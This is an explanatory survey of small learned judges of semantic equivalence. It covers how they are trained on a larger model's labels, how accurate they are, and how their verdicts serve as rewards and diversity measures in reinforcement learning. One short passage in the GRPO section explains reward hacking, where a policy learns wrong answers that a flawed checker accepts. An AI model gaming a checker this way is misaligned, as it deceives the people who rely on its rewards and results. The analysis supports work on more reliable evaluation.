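# Learned judges of semantic equivalence: how they are built from a larger model's labels, how accurate they are, and what happens when they are used as rewards

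## What an equivalence judge decides and what its verdicts are used for

A semantic equivalence judge is a classifier that takes two pieces of free-form text, usually with the question that prompted them, and decides whether they amount to the same thing. Language models answer in prose and mathematics, so grading their answers automatically, or counting how many different answers a model produces, requires many such verdicts. A large language model can supply them, but slowly and at some expense. Researchers therefore often collect verdicts from a large model, the *oracle*, and train a much smaller classifier, a *learned judge*, to reproduce them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, does this for solutions to mathematics problems. Its method, DARLING, uses the learned judge's verdicts as part of the reward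 when training a language model.

Comparing the two strings character by character would take even less computation, but it fails on trivial differences. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a string-matching checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists real cases with even smaller differences, such as a correct "f(x)=2x" that failed against a stored answer of "f(x) = 2 x". Practical checkers tidy up the text first or pass it to algebra software, but they still miss many equivalent answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 mathematical answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four widely used rule-based checkers on them. The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the four checkers rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when it was followed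 by a full stop. One checker also wrongly accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000, because it tolerated any relative error up to one part in ten thousand.

String matching does worse on prose answers. To the question "Did Tesla graduate from the university?", a system answered "He never graduated from the university" where the stored answer was "no". The two share no words, so the answer scores zero on both exact match and word overlap. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected many such cases from a reading-comprehension dataset. They also found wrong answers with high overlap scores, such as "P is not equal to NP", which scores 0.84 out of 1 against the correct answer "NP is not equal to co-NP". Their human raters judged 55% of the pairs that failed exact match to be equivalent. *General-Reasoner*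 (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers across school and university subjects, all of which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them on average, and a learned one accepted 78.7%. Gemini makes mistakes too, but probably too few to explain that gap.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

The word covers at least three different relations, and a judge trained on one of them can be useless for another.

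The narrowest is *same final answer*: ignore the working and compare the results.

A looser standard is whether two responses give the reader the same information. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the variety of a model's output, counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, a story retold with the same plot and new character names is the same story. For short factual answers, Bulian and colleagues use a one-way version: a candidate may replace the reference answer if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or badly superfluous. So a detailed answer can often replace a terse one, but not the reverse. Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is equivalent to "secondary school teachers" only because the question was which teachers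 were retiring.

Another kind of equivalence is *same method of solution*, which DARLING's mathematics judge assesses. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three possible responses to the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that all reach the answers 2 and 3. Two apply the quadratic formula, one writing out x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 before simplifying and the other going straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2. The third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3).

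| Test | The two formula layouts | Formula against factoring |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | different | different |
| Same final answer | same | same |
| Same information, for a user who wants the roots | same | same |
| Same information, for a user learning to solve quadratics | arguable | different |
| Same method | same | different |

The cell is marked "arguable" because a learner might well need the line that the shorter layout skips. Another response might make a sign error when factoring, get (x + 2)(x + 3) and report −2 and −3. It uses the same method as the correct factoring but has a different final answer, so neither sharing a method nor sharing a final answer implies the other.

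Even "same method" can be defined more or less strictly. Hu and colleagues instruct their judge, a large language model, to ignore algebraic rearrangement. Li and colleagues instruct their oracle to also mark two solutions as different when they share a general approach but "differ meaningfully in specific intermediate steps" that are crucial to the solution. A judge that applied this instruction strictly could label some pairs as different that Hu and colleagues' judge would label as the same.

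### Comparing with a reference answer or with another response

Grading compares a response with an answer already known to be right. The same check can produce benchmark scores or training rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if `is_equivalent` holds between the reference answer and the response, and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends entirely on that function. Each response needs one comparison, or a few if there are several acceptable references. A one-way relation like that of Bulian and colleagues is sufficient because the reference always plays the same role.

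A judge can compare responses with each other without a known answer. Its verdict doesn't show whether the responses are correct, since two equivalent responses can both be wrong. The comparisons produce a *partition*, a division of the responses into groups that count as the same. Zhang and colleagues use the number of groups as a measure of variety. In their 2025 test, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct responses out of ten to the same prompt, and the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74.

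Majority voting uses the sizes of the groups. The procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) has a model answer the same question many times and picks the most frequent final answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that voting over 64 answers raised accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark to 60.9%, from 51.7% with single answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the vote as a count of how many extracted answers *equal* each candidate, so the count depends on which answers are judged equivalent. If two responses give "1/2", two give "0.5" and three give "1/3", string matching picks 1/3, even though four of the seven responses give one half.

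The groups also give a measure of how unsure a model is. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one outcome and grows as it spreads out, is 0.94 over the three strings but falls to 0.33 when the two that mean the same are merged. The paper's judge treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to detect arbitrary false answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms the groups from distances between embeddings instead.

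Pairwise verdicts divide responses cleanly into groups only if they are transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A learned judge's verdicts are not guaranteed to be transitive. Zhang and colleagues work around this by comparing each new response with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and putting it in the first group that matches. This always produces a partition, but if the judge is inconsistent, the groups can depend on the order of the responses and on the random draw.

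### Embeddings and the two encoder designs

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The simplest embedding-based judge computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which measures the angle between them, and returns "equivalent" if it is above a threshold. But general similarity is poorly suited to the distinctions above. Hu and colleagues warn that the two formula layouts can count as diverse under embedding distance.

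The usual remedy is to put a small classifier on top of the network and train it on labelled pairs. In *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), the network turns the two texts into embeddings *u* and *v*. The classifier takes *u*, *v* and the element-by-element difference |*u* − *v*|, multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, and converts the result into a probability for each label. Training adjusts both those weights and the network, so the embeddings also shift to reflect the distinction that the labels mark.

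That design encodes each text separately. A *cross-encoder* instead joins the two texts with a separator and runs them through the network in one pass, so any word in one can interact with any word in the other. As *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) explains, this means nothing can be computed in advance, because every new pair needs its own pass. Reimers and Gurevych compared the two designs on finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder needs 49,995,000 passes, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time, while separate encoding needs 10,000 passes, or about five seconds, plus some very fast arithmetic.

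Reading the texts together can be more accurate, and an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych suggests that the advantage is larger on unfamiliar topics. They used arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, counting two arguments as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When training covered all three topics, the larger models of the two designs performed almost equally well, with rank correlations against human scores of 0.764 for the cross-encoder and 0.759 for separate encoding. On a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.603 and 0.531. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to the fact that the cross-encoder can compare the texts directly, almost word by word, while separate encoding has to place each unfamiliar argument correctly in a vector space on its own. Deciding whether two solutions to a new problem share a method seems similar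 to the test on the left-out topic.

### Why a small judge replaces a large one

A prompt with *n* responses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Li and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt in training, which gives 28 pairs. They train on 10,000 prompts for ten passes, so comparing every pair takes 2.8 million verdicts in one training run. In mathematics each response can run to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and the oracle, a model with 70 billion parameters, may write out reasoning before each verdict. Grading the same responses against a reference takes only eight comparisons per prompt.

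A small judge reduces the computation needed to compare answers. Kuhn and colleagues use a cross-encoder with 1.5 billion parameters and note that comparing a pair takes less time than generating a single token from their main model. They also make fewer comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. Encoding each answer separately takes even less computation, since eight answers need only eight passes through the network, followed by 28 light calculations to compare the pairs.

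Instead of training a small judge, Hu and colleagues show all eight solutions to a larger language model in a single query and ask it to group them, which avoids comparing solutions in pairs. They still have to run a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters alongside the 7- or 8-billion-parameter model they are training.

### Reinforcement learning with groups of responses

When verdicts become rewards, the training algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes a group of responses to one prompt. Each of these responses is a *rollout*. A reward function scores every rollout, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each:

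$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far one update can move the policy. If two of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollouts then get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards don't change the policy.

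A response's advantage therefore depends only on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than other methods. Some variants drop the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues do so in DARLING. They argue that when rewards are noisy and close together, the division makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25.

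The algorithm has access only to the reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever a checker accepts, including wrong answers. When a policy learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, this is called reward hacking.

### Measuring success over several attempts

The standard measure for a policy that gets several tries is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The obvious estimate takes the observed success rate *p* and computes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this comes out too low on average. Their replacement draws *n* responses, counts the *c* correct ones, and works out the chance that a random subset of size *k* contains at least one of them:

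$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 5, the formula gives 0.78 and the naive estimate gives 0.67. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its problems. Li and colleagues draw 256 responses per problem and report values up to pass@128.

Two policies with the same accuracy on a single attempt can differ widely in pass@k. A policy that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a policy that solves every problem half the time. With eight attempts per problem, the first policy still scores 0.5, while the second scores above 0.99. Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to push models towards the first pattern, because the policy settles on one dominant method per problem and repeats it in every sample. This is the main reason for wanting a judge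 that can recognise when a solution uses a different method.

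## How the judges are built from an oracle's labels

A classifier learns what counts as the same method from labelled pairs of solutions. The human-labelled pairs that Li and colleagues already had came from open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, so they made new pairs for mathematics. They ran eight language models on problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of competition-style problems, to get varied worked solutions, or *traces*. They then had the oracle, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, label pairs of traces, and fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an embedding model with four billion parameters, to predict those labels.

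Six of the eight models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Four of these are Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, each size in a base version (trained only to continue text) and a chat version with its long "thinking" mode switched off. The other two are Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The two models from outside the family are Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and OctoThinker-8B, which started from a Llama model. The traces therefore come from models that differ more in size and training than in ancestry. That may be acceptable, because the policies that Li and colleagues later train with the judge are also Qwen3 base models. One of these policies, Qwen3-4B-Base, is among the eight, so the judge's training data include solutions like those it produces at the start of reinforcement learning, but not like those it produces once training has changed it.

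Li and colleagues don't say whether the two traces in a pair came from the same model. This could matter a lot because, during reinforcement learning, the judge compares rollouts of a single policy, which tend to share a layout and a length. If most of the labelled pairs mixed two models, the judge could have learned to treat differences in style as signs of a different method, and that cue would be useless for comparing eight rollouts in the same style.

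### The oracle's instructions

The prompt gives the oracle the problem and two solutions, and asks whether the solutions use different strategies. It lists four grounds for answering yes:

- The methods clearly differ, for example algebraic against geometric, or analytical against numerical.
- Key reasoning steps or assumptions differ significantly, even if the final answers match.
- The underlying concepts or representations differ, for example probability against combinatorics.
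- The general approach is the same, but intermediate steps or manipulations that are crucial to the solution differ meaningfully.

The oracle may reason briefly before it must answer yes or no. It isn't asked whether either solution is correct, because DARLING uses a separate rule-based checker for that.

Every item on the list is a reason to call two solutions different. Unlike Hu and colleagues' prompt, this one doesn't list any differences to ignore, such as notation or the amount of working shown. The fourth item also has no clear boundary, because the oracle has to decide which steps are crucial and which differences are meaningful. Suppose two solutions set up the same pair of simultaneous equations, but one eliminates a variable by substitution and the other by subtracting one equation from the other. Under the first three items, the oracle would probably judge the strategies to be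 the same, but under the fourth it could reasonably go either way. If it labels similar pairs of this kind inconsistently, no classifier can learn to predict those labels reliably.

### Details missing from the published description

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues leave out several facts needed to rebuild the judge, including the number of labelled training pairs and the class balance (the share of pairs that the oracle marked as equivalent). Without the class balance, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret. For example, if 85% of the pairs were "different", a classifier that always answered "different" would be right 85% of the time.

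The threshold is also missing. A classifier like this usually outputs a probability that two solutions are equivalent, and its builders choose how high that probability must be for the judge to call them equivalent. A lower threshold produces more *false matches*, where the judge calls two texts equivalent when they are not. A higher one produces more *false splits*, where it calls two equivalent texts different. False matches make a diversity reward undercount variety, while false splits make it overcount.

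The description also does not specify whether the model encodes the two solutions separately or together, as a cross-encoder, which would need far more computation. It is unclear whether the 200 test pairs share problems with the training pairs.

According to the README in a public copy of the code released with *DARLING* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), users must start a server for the classifier and supply the path to a trained checkpoint before running the reinforcement learning. The README has no link to a checkpoint and no steps for training one.

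### Judges trained on human ratings

Other judges learn from people's verdicts, and their builders report more about the data. Bulian and colleagues built BERT matching to judge short answers to reading-comprehension questions. They wanted the mistakes and near misses that real systems make, so they divided the training questions of SQuAD, a standard dataset, into five parts and trained five question-answering models, leaving out a different part each time. Each model then answered the questions in the part it wasn't trained on. Bulian and colleagues discarded the answers that matched the reference exactly and sent the rest to human raters.

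The raters answered up to four yes-or-no questions. They first decided whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it was not, they decided whether it could replace the first under the one-way standard described earlier, which the question spelled out in full. A pair counts as equivalent if the replies are "no" and then "yes". They used the remaining questions to record what went wrong in the other cases. In early rounds, Bulian and colleagues asked only whether the second answer could replace the first, and the raters were often confused. The longer wording worked better. Bulian and colleagues also avoided the word "equivalence" in the task because raters might interpret it differently.

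This produced 9,090 training examples, 69.9% of them rated equivalent. Bulian and colleagues used them to fine-tune BERT-Base, a small language network from 2018, as a cross-encoder that takes the candidate answer, the reference and the question as input. Versions that left out the question or added the source passage were slightly less accurate. Only 2–3% of examples needed a close look at the passage, so the researchers suspect that the network had too few such cases to learn from, while the passage added a lot of irrelevant text. Accuracy was nearly the same with a threshold of 0.5 as with one tuned on the training data.

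BERT matching applies the same one-way standard as its raters, which suits grading but not grouping. For grouping, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts themselves and used 1,000 of them for training. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, on the training pairs. DeBERTa was best at separating equivalent pairs from different ones on a validation set. It also did better than standard text-similarity scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases.

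But the DeBERTa judge can read only 512 tokens at once, including both responses. When Li and colleagues trained on open-ended prompts, a single response could run to 1,024 tokens, so they retrained the judge on the same 1,000 human-labelled pairs with ModernBERT-base, a newer network with a window of 8,192 tokens. Its input is the two responses, with a separator between them and a marker at the end, and the classification layer reads the network's output at that marker. The input doesn't include the prompt, although Bulian and colleagues had found that including the question helped with short answers. The new judge was about as accurate as the old one. Even its window would be too short for mathematics, where two solutions of the maximum length come to 16,384 tokens. That may be one reason the mathematics judge has a different base model, though Li and colleagues don't discuss it.

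In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) combined human and machine labels. They had found that BERT matching accepted pairs such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday" as equivalent on questions unlike its training data, which they blamed partly on loosely defined rules for correctness. Quiz competitions have had to settle disputes over answers for decades, so the researchers adapted the guidelines of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American quiz organisation, and of the television show *Jeopardy!*. One rule accepts widely recognised aliases, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question calls for an approximation.

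Li, Mondal and colleagues wrote five to ten examples for each rule, and GPT-4 generated 4,234 more, each with a verdict. In a manual check of 50, GPT-4 disagreed with people most often about numbers. For example, it tended to accept "2010" for "2008-2010". They then had GPT-4 review its own verdicts against the rules, which improved them. They trained a logistic regression on these examples and human ratings. This is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the input and converts the total into a probability. CFMatch combines the classifier, which takes up less than one megabyte, with a word-overlap score. CFMatch is still partly an oracle-trained judge, because GPT-4 supplied the verdicts for the examples it generated.

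### Small networks over frozen embeddings

Fine-tuning an embedding model with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. In *LEDGER*, Wang and Zhou (2026) leave the embedding model unchanged and train only small networks on top of it, using a single consumer graphics card. They sort short texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, into categories. The difficulty is similar to the one in DARLING. A general embedding model places two requests about the same bank card close together, which is right for sorting by topic but wrong for sorting by the customer's intention.

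For each text, LEDGER finds the 60 nearest others by cosine similarity and sends them to the oracle in six batches of ten. The oracle, Google's Gemma-4-E4B-IT, gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to share the text's category. A pair can receive two scores, because each text may turn up among the other's neighbours. If *n* is the number of scores for a pair and *s* is their sum, the training target is a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with parameters

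$$a = \varepsilon + s, \qquad b = \varepsilon + (n - s)$$

where ε is a fixed prior weight. The mean of this distribution follows the scores, and it becomes narrower as *n* grows. The target therefore records how strongly the oracle favoured a match and also how many scores support it. A yes-or-no label loses both.

LEDGER also uses these scores to link pairs of texts that the oracle scored at least 0.4. A small network then adjusts each text's representation by averaging it with those of texts up to four links away, learning how much weight to give each distance. The pairwise judge is a two-layer network that takes the two adjusted representations, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, and learns to predict the Beta distribution for the pair. It is close to the Sentence-BERT classifier described earlier, with the product added.

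Wang and Zhou tested what each part contributes by removing or replacing it, across seven datasets and four embedding models. Removing the links lowered clustering accuracy by 3.54 percentage points on average. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no verdicts lowered it by 0.84 points. Getting a score from an oracle takes hardly any more work than getting a verdict, so the small gain is probably worth having, though nobody has shown that it holds for long mathematical solutions.

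Their tests of the oracle's instructions are more relevant to DARLING. When the oracle was asked only to rate whether two texts belong to the same class, accuracy with one of the embedding models averaged 67.13% over the seven datasets. Adding a sentence or two about the setting and what a class corresponds to, such as an issue that the bank's support team would resolve in one step, raised the average to 70.65%, with a gain of nearly ten points on one dataset. But a more explicit version, with rules about how fine the categories were and which differences to ignore, lowered the average by 1.52 points. The wording of the criterion can evidently change results by several points, and more detail doesn't always help. Li and colleagues report only one wording for their mathematics oracle.

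| Judge | Source of the labels | Labels for training | What the builders trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT matching | human raters | 9,090 pairs | BERT-Base |
| NoveltyBench judge | the researchers themselves | 1,000 pairs | DeBERTa-v3-large |
| DARLING, open-ended prompts | the same 1,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs | ModernBERT-base |
| CFMatch | human raters and GPT-4 | human ratings plus 4,234 generated examples | logistic regression |
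| DARLING, mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | not stated | Qwen3-Embedding-4B |
| LEDGER | Gemma-4-E4B-IT | up to 60 scores per text | small networks over frozen embeddings |

### Judges with no training for the task

The easiest way to try to avoid this labelling is to use an ordinary embedding model with a threshold on cosine similarity. But in mathematics, embeddings tend to reflect a text's terminology, so two solutions about triangles can have similar embeddings even if one uses coordinates and the other uses similar triangles. Choosing a good threshold also requires some labelled pairs.

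To compute semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues and later Farquhar and colleagues tested for two-way implication, or *entailment*, with a model trained for *natural language inference*. Such a model takes two statements and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't imply anything about the Seine, so a strict judge would treat them as different in meaning. People labelled the training data for implication in general, not for a particular question-answering task.

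Entailment suits short factual answers but is a poor test of whether two solutions use the same method. Two correct solutions to the same problem reach the same conclusion, and in strict logic any two true mathematical statements imply each other. A perfect entailment judge would therefore put every correct solution into one group, while a real judge would group them less predictably because wording also affects its judgments.

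A prompted language model avoids this problem because the prompt can state the criterion. If the model groups all the solutions in a single query, as Hu and colleagues' judge does, they must all fit in the input. Eight solutions of DARLING's maximum length would take 65,536 tokens. The result may also depend on the order of the solutions, and the model can leave one out or put it in two groups.

### From pairwise verdicts to groups

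When a judge compares texts in pairs, its verdicts must still be turned into groups. Every sensible rule for doing this gives the same result if the verdicts are transitive, but if they aren't, no grouping can agree with all of them. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Putting all three together contradicts the verdict on A and C, and splitting them contradicts at least one of the two matches.

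A judge's verdicts can fail to be transitive because the judge makes a mistake, but a similarity threshold can also cause this, even when the judge applies it correctly. For example, suppose three embeddings point at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and "equivalent" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.94 and counts as equivalent, but the outer two have a similarity of 0.77 and don't.

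Judgments of "same method" can also fail to be transitive. Suppose there are three solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Solution A uses the quadratic formula. Solution B completes the square to get (x − 5/2)² = 1/4. Solution C substitutes y = x − 5/2 to get y² − 1/4 = 0, then factors this into (y − 1/2)(y + 1/2) = 0. An oracle could reasonably match A with B, because the formula comes from completing the square for a general quadratic. It could also match B with C, because the substitution has the same effect as completing the square, yet still judge A and C different because A plugs numbers into a formula and C factors.

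The count of distinct methods depends on the rule for grouping responses. *Chained merging* puts two responses in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group and the count is 1, even if A doesn't match C.

Comparing each new response with one representative of each group makes the result depend on the order when B matches both A and C but A and C don't match each other. Kuhn and colleagues use the group's first member as the representative. If B comes first, A and C both join it, forming one group. Otherwise there are two groups, and B joins whichever of A and C came earlier. Zhang and colleagues draw the representative at random from the group. If B comes last, A and C have already started separate groups, and B joins the earlier one. In any other order, the first two responses include B and so form a group, and the third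 joins it only if B is drawn, which happens half the time. Averaged over all six orders, both methods produce two groups two-thirds of the time and one group the rest.

DARLING's reward formula needs no groups. Li and colleagues define the diversity of a response as its average distance from the others:

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

In the paper's worked example, two of the four responses to a request for a programming joke play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three responses and scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes score 1. So *d* must be 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for a pair that matches. But the paper sets *d* equal to the classifier's output, which it defines as 1 for equivalent pairs. This looks like a slip in the notation, because that definition would reward repetition if taken literally.

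For A, B and C the formula gives 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

| Rule | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chained merging | A, B and C together | 1 method |
| Comparison with the first member | together if B comes first, otherwise B with the earlier of A and C | 1 or 2 methods, depending on the order |
| Comparison with a random member | two groups if B comes last, otherwise one or two with equal chance | 1 or 2 methods, depending on the order and the draw |
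| Average pairwise distance | none | diversity of 1/2 for A, 0 for B, 1/2 for C |

The average treats A and C alike, as the verdicts do. If the software first formed the groups {A, B} and {C} and then computed diversity from them, A and B would score 1/2 and C would score 1, purely because of the order in which the responses arrived. DARLING may not avoid this, because Li and colleagues also describe clustering the responses into a partition and calculating their example from partitions, but give no rule for forming one. When the verdicts are consistent, both calculations give a response in a group of *m* out of *n* a score of (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

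The rules also differ in how far a single error spreads. Suppose a judge compares eight solutions, four by each of two methods. It gets every pair within a method right but falsely matches each of the 16 pairs across methods with probability 5%, independently. Chained merging keeps the methods apart only if all 16 of those verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. More than half the time, it merges all eight solutions into one group. Under DARLING's average, each false match lowers the scores of only two solutions, by 1/7 each, so the expected diversity of a solution falls from 0.57 to 0.54.

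Despite this problem with chained merging, chains of matches carry information. If a judge has matched A with B and B with C but never compared A with C, the two matches are decent evidence that A and C belong together. Wang and Zhou use LEDGER's links to let texts influence each other through intermediaries. They note that the further influence travels, the more wrong links it crosses, so their method learns how far to let it travel. A low direct score for A and C still counts against the chain during training. The final groups come from *k*-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. This always yields a partition, but Wang and Zhou supply the correct number of categories in advance, which someone counting the different methods in eight solutions would not know.

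## Agreement with the labels on held-out pairs

Li and colleagues tested their mathematics judge on 200 pairs of solutions that were labelled by the oracle, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and kept out of the training data. The judge matched the oracle's label on 89% of these pairs. This percentage is called its *held-out accuracy*. Because the labels come from the oracle, held-out accuracy here measures how well the judge reproduces the oracle's labels, including the mistaken ones.

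Two hundred pairs is a small sample, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 2.2 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Wilson's version, which works better for shares close to 0 or 1, runs from 84% to 93%. The judge's true error rate could therefore be as low as 7% or as high as 16%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

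The judge for open-ended prompts was tested on even fewer pairs. Li and colleagues' ModernBERT judge agreed with 78% of 100 human labels, and they give 79% for the original NoveltyBench classifier. The difference is one pair, and the intervals are 69–85% and 70–86%, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of several points. Two judges with similar accuracy can also disagree often. If these two made their 22 and 21 mistakes on different pairs, they would disagree on 43 of the 100.

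Bulian and colleagues had far more labels. BERT matching agreed with their human raters on 89.7% of 5,831 test examples, with an interval of 88.9–90.4%. The estimate is nearly the same as for DARLING's mathematics judge, but the interval is less than a fifth as wide.

### Class balance and Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts an accuracy for the class balance. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if the judge gave each verdict as often as it does now, but without looking at the pairs:

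$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The table shows the kappa that 89% accuracy would give at four class balances, assuming the judge gives each verdict as often as the oracle does.

| Share of pairs in the larger class | Kappa | Share of the smaller class judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
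| 50% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 82% |
| 85% | 0.57 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.39 | 45% |

In the last row, a judge that always gave the more common verdict would score 90% and beat the real judge. Any row could be the right one, because the class balance for the mathematics judge is unknown. The oracle's one-sided instructions and the mix of eight models make it plausible that most labels are "different", but they don't show how large that majority is.

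Bulian and colleagues removed all exact matches from the BERT matching test set, so an exact-match checker rejects every remaining pair. Its accuracy of 54.7% must therefore be the share of pairs that the raters called "not equivalent", which gives BERT matching a kappa of about 0.79. In the training data, 69.9% of examples were equivalent, so the judge performed well despite a sizeable shift in class balance. It also clearly beat the simpler method of word overlap with a tuned threshold, which scored 82.9%. A version of BERT matching made symmetric, so that the order of the two answers doesn't matter, scored only 84.6%, presumably because the raters had applied a one-way standard.

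A judge can have almost the same accuracy on two datasets but different levels of skill, as results from a newer judge show. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter network on about a million labels from Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 to decide whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. The judge agreed with Nemotron on 89.3% of answers to SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, and on 89.8% of answers to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

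Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't list the class balances, but these can be estimated from their results for BLEURT, an older text-similarity metric. BLEURT's small and large versions score within 0.1 points of each other on every task, as they would if both rejected nearly every answer. If so, BLEURT's scores of 46.5% on SQuAD-v2 and 80.0% on AIME 2024 are roughly the shares of wrong answers. On the same assumption as in the table, the judge's kappa is about 0.79 for SQuAD-v2 and 0.68 for AIME 2024, even though its accuracy is slightly higher on AIME 2024.

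### The two accuracy figures for the NoveltyBench judge

Zhang and colleagues report two different accuracies for their DeBERTa judge. It scores 79% on a held-out test set of 100 pairs in the main text and 71.0% on a validation set of 100 pairs in the appendix, with an F1 score of 0.811 in both. They trained on all but 100 of their labelled pairs, so the two sets are almost certainly the same.

The F1 score makes it possible to check which figure is right. It treats one of the two classes as "positive". If *TP* is the number of positive pairs that the judge recognises and *E* is its total number of errors, then

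$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

The accuracy of 71.0% is probably a mistake for 79%, the figure Li and colleagues give for this classifier. On 100 pairs, 79% accuracy means 21 errors. With 45 true positives and 34 true negatives, F1 is then 90/111, which matches the reported 0.811. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no number of true positives then gives an F1 of 0.811, since 62 give 0.810 and 63 give 0.813.

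With only 9 true negatives, the judge would have been bad at recognising one of the two classes, and kappa would be at most about 0.28. With counts of 45 and 34, kappa is between 0.57 and 0.59, regardless of how the 21 errors divide into false matches and false splits. Kappa is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which class they treat as positive, so we can't tell from the counts which kind of error is more common. If "equivalent" is positive, the judge correctly matched 45 pairs and correctly separated 34, and between 45 and 66 of the 100 pairs were truly equivalent. If "different" is positive, those two counts swap, and between 34 and 55 were truly equivalent. Giving the same answer every time would have scored at most 66% in either case, and the judge scored 79%, so it did learn something. Its kappa is still lower than that of BERT matching,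 but its task is also harder because the texts are longer and people have more room to disagree about them.

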